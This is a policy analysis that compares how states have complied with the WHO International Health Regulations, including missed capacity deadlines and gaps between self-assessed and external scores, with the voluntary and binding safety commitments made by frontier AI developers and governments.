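# What compliance with the International Health Regulations suggests about international AI safety commitments

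## What the health rules require and what has been promised on AI

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the binding international rules on outbreaks and other health threats that can spread across borders. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, administers them. Each state must build the means to detect outbreaks, tell WHO about dangerous ones within a day of assessing them, and keep its border restrictions within limits. The Regulations set no penalty for a state that fails to do so. WHO's overview page, *International Health Regulations*, lists 196 States Parties (states bound by the Regulations), including all 194 WHO members.

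No commitment on artificial intelligence (AI) has as wide a reach as the Regulations. Since 2023 companies and governments have made separate commitments about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most are voluntary, some are law in one region or one American state, and others are still proposals. Many nonetheless include measures similar to those in the Regulations, such as early reporting of serious events and some form of outside review. The Regulations have been in force since 2007, long enough to see how governments behave under such duties when nobody can punish them for a breach.

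### From SARS to a binding text

The Regulations replaced an older set of rules under the same name, which by the end of the twentieth century covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO's members began to revise those rules in 1995 but made slow progress until the outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often fatal form of pneumonia. The first known cases appeared in Guangdong province in southern China in November 2002. The Chinese government first officially reported the outbreak to WHO in February 2003, after WHO had heard rumours and asked about them. The old rules did not require China to report SARS, because it was not one of the three diseases they covered. The virus reached more than two dozen countries and killed nearly 800 people before health authorities contained it in July 2003.

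The 2005 revision closed both gaps. It applies to any event that may threaten other countries' health, "irrespective of origin or source", and is not limited to a fixed list of diseases, so a chemical leak can qualify as well as a virus. It also allows WHO to act on information from sources other than the government concerned.

The Regulations rest on an unusual power in WHO's constitution. Once the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's members, adopts a set of regulations, they bind every member that does not object in time, whereas an ordinary treaty binds only the states that ratify it. For the 2005 text, states had 18 months from the formal notice to reject it or enter a reservation (an exception for themselves), and the Regulations took effect six months after that. Amendments follow the same route. According to WHO, the current text, which includes the amendments in the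 Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024), applies to 182 of the 196 States Parties.

This opt-out procedure explains the near-universal membership. It also makes membership weaker evidence of a government's willingness to comply than taking a treaty through parliament would be, because a government can become bound by the Regulations by doing nothing.

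Even binding membership can be unsettled, as it is for the United States, home to most of the leading frontier AI developers. The US government gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave WHO, and the US health department's statement *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (HHS, 2026) announced on 22 January 2026 that it had done so. As of April 2026, WHO still described the notice as pending before its governing bodies. Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?*, a legal analysis from early 2026, argues that the exit has no legal effect yet. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice if it paid its dues for the current fiscal year, but it owed at least $133 million. It is also unclear whether a state that leaves WHO leaves the Regulations too, since their only withdrawal clause is for states that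 joined them from outside WHO.

### What a State Party must do

The duties begin well before an outbreak. A state must first have what the Regulations call core capacities, the minimum national abilities to detect, assess, report and respond to health threats. An annex sets these out level by level. Local health workers must be able to notice more illness or death than is normal for the place and season, and to pass the information upwards. National officials must be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, and they need laboratories, specialist staff and an emergency plan. Designated ports and airports have their own requirements. States had five years to meet these requirements from the date the Regulations took effect for them, so the deadline for most was June 2012. They could get a two-year extension and, in exceptional circumstances, two more years.

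Two instruments track these capacities. In the annual self-assessment, each state must score itself and send WHO the result, and states have used a questionnaire called SPAR for this since 2018. A state may also volunteer for a Joint External Evaluation (JEE), in which a visiting team of foreign and WHO experts reviews the same capacities with national officials.

Each state must also run a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. The focal point handles notification, the system's central duty. When something unusual happens on its territory, a state works through a decision chart with four questions: whether the public health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it carries a significant risk of international spread, and whether it carries a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. If at least two answers are yes, the state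 must notify WHO. A few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, require notification in every case. After notifying WHO, the state must keep sending details such as laboratory results and numbers of cases and deaths.

States must give notification of an event within 24 hours of assessing it, but they carry out the assessment themselves. A government that is slow to investigate, or that prefers not to reach a conclusion, can therefore delay the start of its own deadline. The requirement to assess urgent reports within 48 hours makes such delay harder but still possible, because someone must first pass the report up to the national level.

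WHO may gather reports from sources such as the press, other governments and individual doctors without waiting for the state concerned to notify it. Before acting on these reports, it must put them to that state in a verification request. The state has 24 hours to give an initial reply or acknowledgement, along with whatever information is available. Under the Regulations, "verification" means that the state itself confirms or denies what WHO has heard. This is narrower than its meaning in arms control, which is checking by inspection, measurement or other evidence whether a party keeps an agreement. WHO can offer to help assess the event on the spot, and the state can decline. If it declines and the danger is great enough, WHO can share what it knows with other states.

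The Regulations give some protection to states that report. WHO must generally withhold information that a state has volunteered until certain conditions are met, such as confirmed international spread or the declaration of a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the formal global alert. WHO's Director-General takes advice from a committee of experts and consults the affected state before declaring a PHEIC, but can do so over that state's objection. Since September 2025 there has also been a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency. Either declaration allows WHO to recommend measures to all countries, and the Regulations define these recommendations as "non-binding advice".

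The last main duty is meant to restrain how other countries react to an outbreak, because a country that reports one risks losing trade and visitors. Under Article 43, a state may impose additional health measures (border or trade restrictions that go beyond WHO's recommendations), but it must base them on scientific principles and the available evidence, and they must be no more restrictive than reasonably available alternatives. If a measure refuses entry to travellers or goods, or delays them by more than 24 hours, the state must inform WHO within 48 hours and give its health reasons. It must also review the measure within three months. WHO may ask the state to reconsider but cannot overrule it.

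Article 56 sets out how states settle disputes. They negotiate first, and if that fails they may agree to refer the matter to the Director-General. Arbitration is compulsory only between states that have both accepted it in advance. The article provides for no fines or loss of rights for a state that hides an outbreak. However, Just Security notes that WHO's governing bodies can suspend the voting rights of members that fall two years behind with their dues, and have recently done so to Afghanistan, Venezuela and Yemen, among others.

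### What companies and governments have promised on AI

No international AI agreement combines global membership with specific binding duties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) surveyed international efforts in early 2025 and found that many relied on voluntary commitments or broad principles. One of the efforts it lists is a treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law in general terms and creates no system for reporting dangerous events to an international body.

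The voluntary promise with the widest international membership is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies from several countries signed, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, and a few more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework stating what level of risk from its models it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. No institution is responsible for receiving or judging them.

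The G7 group of large industrial democracies produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023 through its Hiroshima process. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting framework to go with the code. Companies that choose to take part fill in a questionnaire about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. Of all the AI commitments, this is the closest in form to the annual self-assessment of health capacities, though states are required to complete that assessment.

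The newest voluntary deal is a national one, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). President Donald Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team that checks those controls. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee should oversee the whole arrangement. The reports go to that committee, so the accord gives neither the government nor the public a right to see them.

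Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as the formal adoption of industry self-regulation. The text leaves room for later laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start".

On 3 December 2026 the government's AI task force met the accord's signatories. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in place of xAI. They agreed deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The Semafor report describes the accord as "nonbinding". The companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December, so the accord's central promise of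 outside audit was not yet due in early December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported further dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

Frontier developers have binding duties only in particular jurisdictions. The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category it defines partly by training compute, the total calculation used to train a model. Scholefield and colleagues give the threshold as 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Providers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

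California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws require reports of AI incidents, events in which an AI system causes serious harm or comes close to it, but their definitions differ and their deadlines range from a day to about two weeks.

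On 30 November 2026 the office of the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the forum of the largest economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The proposal does not bind any other government, and its legal form is undecided.

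Researchers have proposed going further. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that would require audits of any model above a compute threshold and let a network of national AI safety institutes pause its development. The thresholds in the designs they reviewed vary widely. One is 10<sup>21</sup> operations and another is 10<sup>25</sup>, which is ten thousand times higher.

| Commitment | Main duty | Legal force, early December 2026 | Recipient of reports | Penalty |
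|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | Build capacities, notify events, justify extra border measures | Binding on 196 states | WHO | None |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Publish a safety framework; hold back models with intolerable risks | Voluntary | None named; frameworks are public | None |
| Hiroshima reporting framework (2025) | Answer questions on risk management | Voluntary | OECD, which publishes the answers | None |
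| White House Accord (2026) | Internal controls, outside audit, board oversight | Voluntary | A committee of each company's board | None |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Binding in the EU | European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California law | Publish a framework; report critical incidents | Binding in the state | Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation |
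| New York law | Similar to California's | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | State authorities | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Manchester Compact | Oversight, disclosure, independent checks | Proposal | Undecided | Undecided |

### What the comparison can test

States have complied unevenly with their binding health duties. AI promises have less legal force, but it follows that companies and governments will keep them less well only if legal force was what made states comply. The Regulations carry no penalties, so their legal force consists of an acknowledged duty and any embarrassment or pressure that comes with breaking it. A voluntary promise made publicly in the presence of the president of the United States may carry much of the same pressure. The health record is less informative about the EU and state laws, because a frontier developer that ignores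 those laws can lose money in a way that no State Party can under the Regulations.

The relevance of each failure to AI companies also depends on its cause. A poor country with no laboratory cannot detect an outbreak, however sincerely it accepted the duty to do so, but that tells us little about companies with billions of dollars to spend. A government that keeps quiet about a known outbreak to protect its trade is a closer comparison, because a frontier developer with a damaging incident could have a similar motive. The two sets of commitments also differ in who chose the terms. The signatories of the White House Accord agreed to a short text with few specifics, and if they all comply, it may be because the text required little that they were not already prepared to do.

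Compliance is easier to judge when a duty is specific, such as sending a notification within 24 hours of an assessment (if the date of the assessment is known) or having core capacities in place by June 2012. The Seoul commitments set one such deadline, in February 2025, and the accord's first is 31 December 2026.

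## The missed deadlines for national health capacities

States had until June 2012 to put their core capacities in place. Of the 193 states that faced this deadline, 42 told WHO they had met it. Late in the second extension, the number was still only 65. Poverty explains much of the shortfall, but the duty was also vague and came with no funding, and WHO granted more time to every state that asked.

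### What Annex 1 demands

Annex 1 of the Regulations requires national health authorities to have laboratories, specialist staff, an emergency plan, transport for outbreak teams, and a direct link to senior officials who can approve containment measures quickly. It also requires each designated airport or port to have a coordinator, arrangements for quarantine, and a space to interview sick travellers away from other passengers.

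The Ebola epidemic in West Africa began in Guinea, which lacked many of the required capacities. The first case occurred in a remote village in late December 2013. On 24 January the head of a local health post told district officials about five deaths, as the annex requires. A medical team visited, found bacteria in patients' samples and mistook the disease for cholera. More people died, but nobody reported or investigated those deaths, and the disease reached the capital before a laboratory in France identified the virus in late March. By then Guinea had 49 known cases and 29 deaths. The committee that WHO appointed to review how the Regulations had worked in the epidemic called weak core capacities a key factor in the spread, but put more of the blame on wider problems such as poor health care, bad roads and too few trained staff.

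The annex does not specify how many laboratories or trained staff are enough. *The Failure of 'Core Capacities' under the WHO International Health Regulations* (Bartolini, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of obligation in the annex. Some require a definite result, such as a national response plan, and an outsider can easily check whether one exists. Others require reasonable care, such as being able to work out quickly which control measures an outbreak needs, and a government can always argue that it meets that standard. Both kinds apply equally to rich and poor countries, because the system depends on having no gaps.

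WHO tried to supply the missing detail in a checklist, first issued in 2010. Its items included whether a country had staff trained to ship infectious samples safely and whether it could refer ten hazardous specimens a year to a reference laboratory. But the checklist was guidance, and Bartolini doubts that it could settle whether a state had met its legal minimum.

### Two extensions and three counts

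Some governments expected countries to miss the deadline. At a WHO Executive Board meeting before it, Burundi said that African countries could not possibly be ready in time, and India asked for an extension. Estonia, speaking for the European Union, predicted that many countries would be late, according to *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)*, a set of notes by the People's Health Movement, an activist network.

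| Date of count | Said they had the capacities | Requested more time | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | 42 | 118 | 33 |
| November 2014 | 64 | 81 | 48 |
| November 2015 | 65 | 84 | 44 |

The first two rows come from WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2015), the report of the committee that advised on second extensions. The third comes from the Ebola review. The 33 in the first row is the total of 193 minus the other two groups. Bartolini gives 38, which does not fit that total. The counts leave out three states that joined the Regulations later and had later deadlines. All three rows are based on governments' own reports about themselves, and outside reviewers often gave lower marks.

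States had to cite exceptional circumstances to get a second extension. Some described decades of war or a collapse of government, while others cited natural disasters or simply a need for more time. The committee advised WHO's Director-General to grant every request, including any that came in later, and asked only that the reply note whether the state had sent an adequate plan. By November 2015, 16 of the 84 states with a second extension had still not submitted a plan. The same committee listed countries' focus on extending deadlines instead of expanding capacities as one of the obstacles to progress. Its advice probably made that problem worse, since a state with no plan got the same two years as a state with a good one.

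The last extension ran out in June 2016, and the Regulations do not provide for a third. In May 2016, the Director-General had acknowledged that many countries still lacked the capacities, but Bartolini points out that she did not name those countries. WHO later drew up a five-year strategic plan for preparedness, which the World Health Assembly welcomed in 2018.

Later publications give percentages that seem to conflict. *Assessing countries capacity for public health emergencies preparedness and response* (Fossouo, Mouiche and colleagues, 2020) puts the share of states that had met the requirements in 2014 at about 30%, and *Toward a Common Secure Future* puts it at "just over 30%". Both cite the committee on second extensions, which counted 64 out of 193, or 33%. *Achieving global health security* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2016) divides the same 64 by all 196 States Parties and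 also finds that two-thirds had fallen short.

*What's holding back international health regulations?*, a World Economic Forum article by a member of the Ebola review committee, gives a very different figure, stating that "almost 50 per cent" of states had yet to comply fully, even after the maximum extensions. The article gives no count. By the committee's numbers, 128 of 193 states, or 66%, had not declared themselves compliant. The 84 states with a second extension made up 43%, so the article's figure probably covers only them and omits the 44 that had told WHO nothing. Some of those 44 may have had the capacities without reporting it, as the committee on second extensions suggested, so 66% may overstate the share of states that lacked the capacities.

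### Inability and unwillingness

The Regulations came with no budget. Article 44 asks states to help one another with money and expertise but sets no amounts. A committee called for funds in 2011, after the 2009 influenza pandemic, and an expert panel did so again after Ebola. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) notes that the second proposal largely repeated the first. WHO could not fill the gap itself because nearly 80% of its budget comes from voluntary contributions, much of which donors earmark for particular purposes.

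Few estimates exist of what the core capacities cost. The Ebola review cites one study of an imaginary South-East Asian country of 60 million people that starts from nothing. Setting up the capacities would cost $79.3 million, and running them would cost $151 million to $204 million a year, or roughly $2.50 to $3.40 per person. These costs come on top of basic health services, which some governments already could not afford. The review also cites a World Bank estimate that 139 low- and middle-income countries would together need $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year to meet international standards for controlling diseases that pass from animals to people. For comparison, the Bank put the economic loss from Ebola in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone alone at $2.2 billion.

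Preparedness may therefore be a good investment for the world but a poor one for the government that pays for it. *Accountability of Member States for Achieving the IHR Core Capacities* (Legge, 2025) argues that much of the benefit goes to people in other countries. A poor state could often save more of its own citizens by spending the same money on vaccinating children, safe childbirth or clean water. Officials made a similar point in interviews for the World Economic Forum article, and one said that education came before health in their country's budget. Some ministers also resented criticism from rich governments that had themselves broken the Regulations by restricting travel from Africa during the Ebola epidemic. Such a government could pay for some of the capacities but has better uses for the money, so the obstacle is neither pure inability nor bad faith.

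The Ebola review warned against blaming non-compliance on a lack of political will, since many states were severely short of money and trained people, and some barely knew what the Regulations required. But it said some countries could pay for the capacities from their own budgets if they had the will. GCSP likewise attributes some cases to scarce resources and others to politics. Neither source says how many states belong in each group, and the record does not allow a firm count.

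How states handled the cheapest duties gives a rough indication of how far cost explains their lapses. A government with no money for laboratories can still write to WHO and ask for more time, as 81 had done by November 2014. Cost is a weaker excuse for the 48 that had sent nothing, although a ministry in a war zone or with constant staff turnover may fail to do even this. WHO's online record of annual reports, *IHR States Parties Self-Assessment Annual Reporting*, lists Ireland, a rich country, among the states that sent none for 2016.

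Rich states also gave low and inconsistent priority to preparedness in other countries. In 2014 the United States and 26 other countries launched the Global Health Security Agenda, a voluntary programme outside WHO, partly out of frustration at slow progress under the Regulations. The United States was funding work in 30 countries at the time. According to Bartolini, a later US administration reduced its role and funding, and the programme's funding then fell worldwide. The 2024 amendments to the Regulations added a mechanism to coordinate finance. WHO's emergency workforce has shrunk by 23%, according to an oversight committee (cited in Ramakrishnan 2026, *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies*).

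The effect of having no penalties is harder to judge. A state suffers no consequences if its annual report is late, incomplete or missing, and no outside body questions its scores. Fining Liberia would not have helped it build a laboratory, and could have left it with less money to do so. Penalties might have persuaded states that had the money but chose not to act. WHO has never been able to impose penalties, so there is no case to compare.

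### Why more reports do not mean more capacity

States have become much better at submitting their self-assessments. WHO sent out its 2014 questionnaire in March, and only 78 states had returned it by 11 December, according to WHO's *IHR and Ebola* (2015). WHO received 127 reports for 2016 and 189 for 2018. For 2023 it received 194 out of 196, the highest rate since 2010, according to its *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). For 2025, Ramakrishnan gives 191 out of 197. The 197 may be an error, since WHO's overview page lists 196 States Parties, but the rate is 97% either way.

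Reporting improved without penalties. In 2018 WHO replaced a form of more than 250 yes-or-no questions with SPAR, which at first had 24 indicators, each scored on five levels. Bartolini credits the simpler form with helping to raise the number of reports but thinks it is less informative. For example, a state can now claim the top score for emergency resources if it regularly tests and updates its mechanisms for mobilising them, with no required number of staff or hospital beds. WHO's regional offices also help states with their capacities, and every country in WHO's African region has reported for seven years running.

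The submission rate measures only whether states report, so a state that gives itself the lowest mark on every indicator counts the same as one that gives itself the highest. In 2018, 189 states reported, and about two-thirds had poor or modest preparedness (levels 1 to 3 out of 5) on an assessment that combined their own scores with other WHO data. The Global Health Security Index, an independent ranking, gave countries an average of 40.2 out of 100 in 2019. Ramakrishnan complains that WHO's account of 2025 includes the submission rate but no trend in capacities.

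Average scores can also change because different states report. *Progress on International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities* gives the average for WHO's Western Pacific region as 68% in 2021, 72% in 2022 and 66% in 2023, while the number of states reporting went from 22 to 19 to 26. Individual scores ranged from 38% for Nauru to 99% for Japan, so a few small islands joining or dropping out can shift the average even if no country's capacities change. Some countries' own scores did fall. Mongolia's went from 78% to 72% to 66%, which could mean its capacities weakened or its officials marked more strictly.

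### A capacity duty for AI

The AI commitments made so far place most of their duties on companies. But an incident report to California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, is of little use unless someone there can understand and act on it. An international capacity duty would require each participating government to employ evaluators who can test a frontier model without relying on the developer's results. It would also require an office with access to senior decision-makers and staff to receive incident reports at any hour. Nearly every state had a national focal point, but the Ebola review found that many of them lacked the authority, training and resources for their work.

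Some governments have already paid for part of this. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and in its 2024 budget the US Congress set aside up to $10 million for an American institute. Both were initial sums, set by national decisions that a later government could reverse. An agreement that relied on such institutes would need to commit its members to several years of funding, or it could lose evaluators to budget cuts like those that hit the Global Health Security Agenda.

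Deadlines for AI safety commitments should differ between countries. The health rules needed every state from the start because outbreaks can begin anywhere, but only a few countries host frontier AI developers, and most of those are rich. These countries could reasonably have a year to open a reporting office and two or three years to build a testing team, though they would have to compete with AI companies for specialists. Poorer countries could share evaluators and receive outside money as they met agreed milestones. The Ebola review recommended learning from Gavi, the vaccine alliance, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which tie funding to results.

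Governments should also have to demonstrate the capacity, for instance by testing a newly released model within a fixed number of days or handling an unannounced practice report at night. An extension should depend on a published plan and a budget, which WHO did not insist on in 2014.

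## Self-assessed scores compared with outside reviews

Under the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), which began in 2016, outside teams score many of the capacities that only the states themselves had scored before. In the first two years, these teams typically rated a country about one level lower on a five-level scale than its own report implied. The gap shrank after WHO replaced the self-report form in 2018. More candid reporting may explain some of the change, but the new form's scoring rules probably explain most of it.

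WHO had doubts about the self-reports before any outside team had visited. After the West African Ebola epidemic, its concept note *Development, monitoring and evaluation of functional core capacity* (2015) acknowledged that states' answers did "not always correspond to the reality in the field". The note attributed this to poor methods of collecting and checking data rather than to dishonesty.

### How each score is calculated

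The 256-question form, in use from 2010 to 2017, also allowed the answer "not known", which WHO counted as "no". The first question in WHO's *IHR Monitoring Questionnaire* (2011), for example, is whether the state has assessed its relevant laws and regulations.

WHO's *IHR Core Capacity Monitoring Framework* (2013) explains how the answers became a percentage. Each indicator consisted of several elements, such as a written plan or a trained response team, and the score was the share of required elements that the state had. All elements had equal weight, so a state with eight of ten scored 80% whichever two it lacked, although WHO's experts accepted that some elements mattered more than others. A score of 100% meant that the state had met what WHO regarded as the minimum, and anything beyond that earned no extra credit.

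SPAR ended this partial credit. WHO's *State Party Self-Assessment Annual Reporting Tool* (2018) sets five levels and requires a state to meet everything in one level before it can claim the next. On the indicator for national focal points, level 1 requires the state to have designated one, level 3 adds written terms of reference, and level 5 adds regular tests of the focal point's performance. Each level is worth 20 percentage points, so a state at level 3 scores 60% on that indicator, according to WHO's *SDG indicator metadata* (2024).

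The new rule can lower a score sharply even when nothing in the country has changed. The SPAR instructions give the example of a state that has everything in levels 1, 3, 4 and 5 but only part of level 2. That state must choose level 1, which gives it 20%. If each level contained two elements, the state would lack one of ten, and counting elements, as the old questionnaire did, would give it 90%.

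The JEE also uses levels from 1 to 5. *Joint external evaluation of the international health regulations (2005) capacity*, a study of South Sudan's evaluation, lists them as no capacity, limited capacity, developed capacity, demonstrated capacity and sustainable capacity. The country first scores itself, which took South Sudan's officials five days in October 2017. The outside team then visits for about a week. The team's score is not fully independent, because the team starts from the country's self-assessment.

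The two instruments also differ in detail. In *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities*, Razavi, Collins and colleagues (2021) found JEE equivalents for 23 of SPAR's 24 indicators. In ten of those matches, the JEE was more detailed. For example, SPAR has one indicator for communicating with the public and partners in an emergency, while the JEE has five. A government could therefore answer both honestly and still score higher on SPAR.

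### The gap under the old questionnaire

The first comparison, by Tsai and Katz (2018) in *Measuring Global Health Security*, covered 32 countries with both self-assessed and outside scores for the same year. The outside scores were consistently 1 to 1.5 points lower on the five-point scale.

Three WHO officials, Kandel, Chungong and Mahjour (2019), reported a similar gap for 2017 in *Improvement in annual reporting of self-assessments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*. The average self-score was 75%, and the average outside score was 56%. The difference ranged from 9 points for ports, airports and land crossings to 30 points for outbreak response. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.59, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together, so states that rated themselves highly tended to get higher outside scores too, but with many exceptions.

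The size of the gap depends partly on how researchers convert a percentage into a level. Tsai and Turbat (2020), in *Is countries’ transparency associated with gaps between countries’ self and external evaluations*, divided each percentage by 20. For coordination, which covers joint work between ministries and contact with WHO, states gave themselves an average of 84.14% for 2016, which converts to 4.21. Outside teams gave an average of 2.74, a gap of 1.47 levels.

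Dividing by 20 turns 0% into 0, but the lowest possible JEE score is 1. A conversion that stretches 0–100% across the whole range from 1 to 5 gives

1 + (4 × 0.8414) = 4.37,

and the gap widens to 1.63 levels.

Both conversions treat 100% as equal to level 5, which is doubtful. On the old questionnaire, 100% meant that a state had the minimum capacity, whereas level 5 on the JEE means capacity that the country can sustain. If 100% were matched to level 4 instead, the states' average would be 3.52 and the gap would fall to 0.78. If it were matched to level 3, the average would be 2.68, slightly below the outside reviewers' score. WHO wrote the questionnaire's scoring rules before the JEE existed, so they do not settle which level matches 100%. A lower outside score therefore does not by itself show that a state claimed capacity it lacked.

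The two averages for coordination also cover different sets of countries. The self-assessed average of 84.14% comes from 127 states, and the outside average of 2.74 comes from 74. Rich countries were less likely to invite an outside team, and if the states without an evaluation had stronger capacities, comparing the averages exaggerates the gap. This can't fully explain the gap, however, because Tsai and Turbat also compared countries' self-scores for 2016 with the same countries' outside scores and found a statistically significant difference for every capacity except human resources, or 12 of the 13.

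### The gap since 2018

In 2018, the first year of the new form, the gap almost vanished. Kandel and colleagues reported averages of 53.2% for self-scores and 52.6% for outside scores, and the correlation rose to 0.87. Scores still differed in individual areas. States scored themselves 5 points below the outside reviewers on diseases that pass from animals to people, and 6 points above them on preparedness.

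There are reasons to treat this result with some caution. The article does not say how many countries it covers. Its authors also worked in the WHO department responsible for preparedness under the Regulations. WHO had an interest in showing that the new scores were reliable, because it had just adopted the average SPAR score as a measure of progress towards its target of protecting a billion more people from health emergencies.

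Researchers outside WHO were less satisfied. Stone, Weg and colleagues assessed whether the US Department of Defense could use the scores to plan its health work with partner countries, in *Lack of Alignment Between WHO Joint External Evaluation and State Party Self-Assessment* (2022). Using data from 2018 and 2019, they tried three ways of matching the scales. One divided the SPAR percentages evenly into five bands, and another scaled them down towards the lower JEE scores. They concluded that the two systems were still not aligned, partly because they defined many capacities differently. The researchers tested related capacities separately, so a low self-score on one could not cancel out a high self-score on another, as it can in an overall average.

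*An ecological study on the association between International Health Regulations (IHR) core...* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compared 96 countries' self-assessed SPAR scores for 2019 with their scores from outside JEE reviews between 2016 and 2019. The correlation was 0.92, but the JEE scores were lower overall. Both can be true because a constant difference between two sets of scores doesn't affect their correlation. If every state reported ten points more than its true score, the reported and true scores would still correlate perfectly.

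Lee and colleagues' figures allow another comparison of coordination scores, this time with both averages drawn from the same 96 countries. States gave themselves 64.7%, which equals a level of 3.24 because WHO calculates SPAR percentages by multiplying the level by 20. Outside reviewers gave 2.73. The gap of about 0.5 is a third of the earlier one, and nearly all the narrowing came from lower self-scores, since the outside average had been 2.74. Coordination still had the widest gap of the 15 areas they matched. The average gap across all 15 was about 3.5 percentage points.

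*Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far. It covers 108 cases, from 93 states, in which a state completed both a self-assessment and a JEE in the same calendar year between 2016 and 2023. Self-assessed scores were on average 13.2 points higher than JEE scores, but the gap fell from 20 points at the start of the period to 6 at the end.

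| Comparison | Scores from | Size | Self-score minus outside score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and Katz | Old questionnaire | 32 countries | 1 to 1.5 levels (20 to 30 points) |
| Kandel and colleagues | 2017, old questionnaire | Not stated | 18 points |
| Kandel and colleagues | 2018, SPAR | Not stated | 0.5 points |
| Lee and colleagues | SPAR 2019, JEE 2016–2019 | 96 countries | About 3.5 points |
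| Bishowkarma and colleagues | 2016–2017, old questionnaire | 52 evaluations | 20 points |
| Bishowkarma and colleagues | 2018–2020, mostly SPAR | 31 evaluations | 8 points |
| Bishowkarma and colleagues | July 2022–2023, SPAR | 22 evaluations | 6 points |

The table omits three evaluations from 2021 and early 2022, which are too few to indicate a trend. Everyone who wrote the 2026 study worked for WHO, and two of them, Kandel and Chungong, had also written the 2019 article. Their later result, a gap of 8 points for 2018 to 2020, is less flattering to WHO than the earlier figure of 0.5. They attribute the difference to the additional years of data.

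In the latest period, self-assessed and outside scores did not differ significantly on 25 of 28 matched indicators, but with only 22 evaluations, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. Two of the three exceptions concerned infection control in health care. The third was the work of the national focal point, so states may still overrate themselves on the function that early warning depends on most.

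### Development and civil liberties

If governments inflated their scores for show, the gap should be larger where journalists and citizens cannot easily contradict them. Tsai and Turbat tested this by checking whether two characteristics of a country predicted if its gap was above or below average. One was the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. The other was a civil-liberties rating from Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political freedom.

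More developed countries had about three times the odds of an above-average gap (odds ratio 3.18, 95% confidence interval 1.71 to 5.93). The odds ratio for civil liberties was 0.69, but its confidence interval (0.30 to 1.57) includes 1, so the data are compatible with an effect in either direction or none. Tsai and Turbat suggest that rich countries have many experts who may disagree with outside reviewers about what a good score requires, whereas countries with few resources get low scores from both their own assessors and the reviewers.

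The conversion method may have produced part of this result. It divides each percentage self-score by 20, so 40% becomes 2.0 and 90% becomes 4.5. Stretching the percentages across levels 1 to 5 would give 2.6 and 4.6 instead. Dividing by 20 therefore shrinks the gap by 0.6 of a level for the low scorer but by only 0.1 for the high scorer. Poorer countries generally score lower, so the method makes their gaps look smaller relative to those of rich countries.

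The 2026 data do not support the development finding either. The average gap was 11.0 points in high-income countries, 11.5 in low-income countries and 16.9 in lower-middle-income countries. Thirteen of the 19 high-income cases came from 2016 and 2017, when gaps were widest, which should have raised the high-income average. The confidence intervals overlap, so the safest reading is that the data show no clear relation between wealth and the gap.

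### Why the gap narrowed

Self-scores began to fall before the new form was introduced. Tsai and Turbat found that states rated themselves significantly lower for 2017 than for 2016 on all 13 capacities, though the questionnaire used the same yes-or-no format in both years. The published averages fell by about 6 points, partly because the 2017 figures include 36 more countries. Governments may have expected outsiders to check their claims, or learned from the first JEEs what a strong capacity looks like. Tsai and Turbat add that some may have lost funding. Only the first explanation would mean that governments had knowingly overrated themselves in earlier reports.

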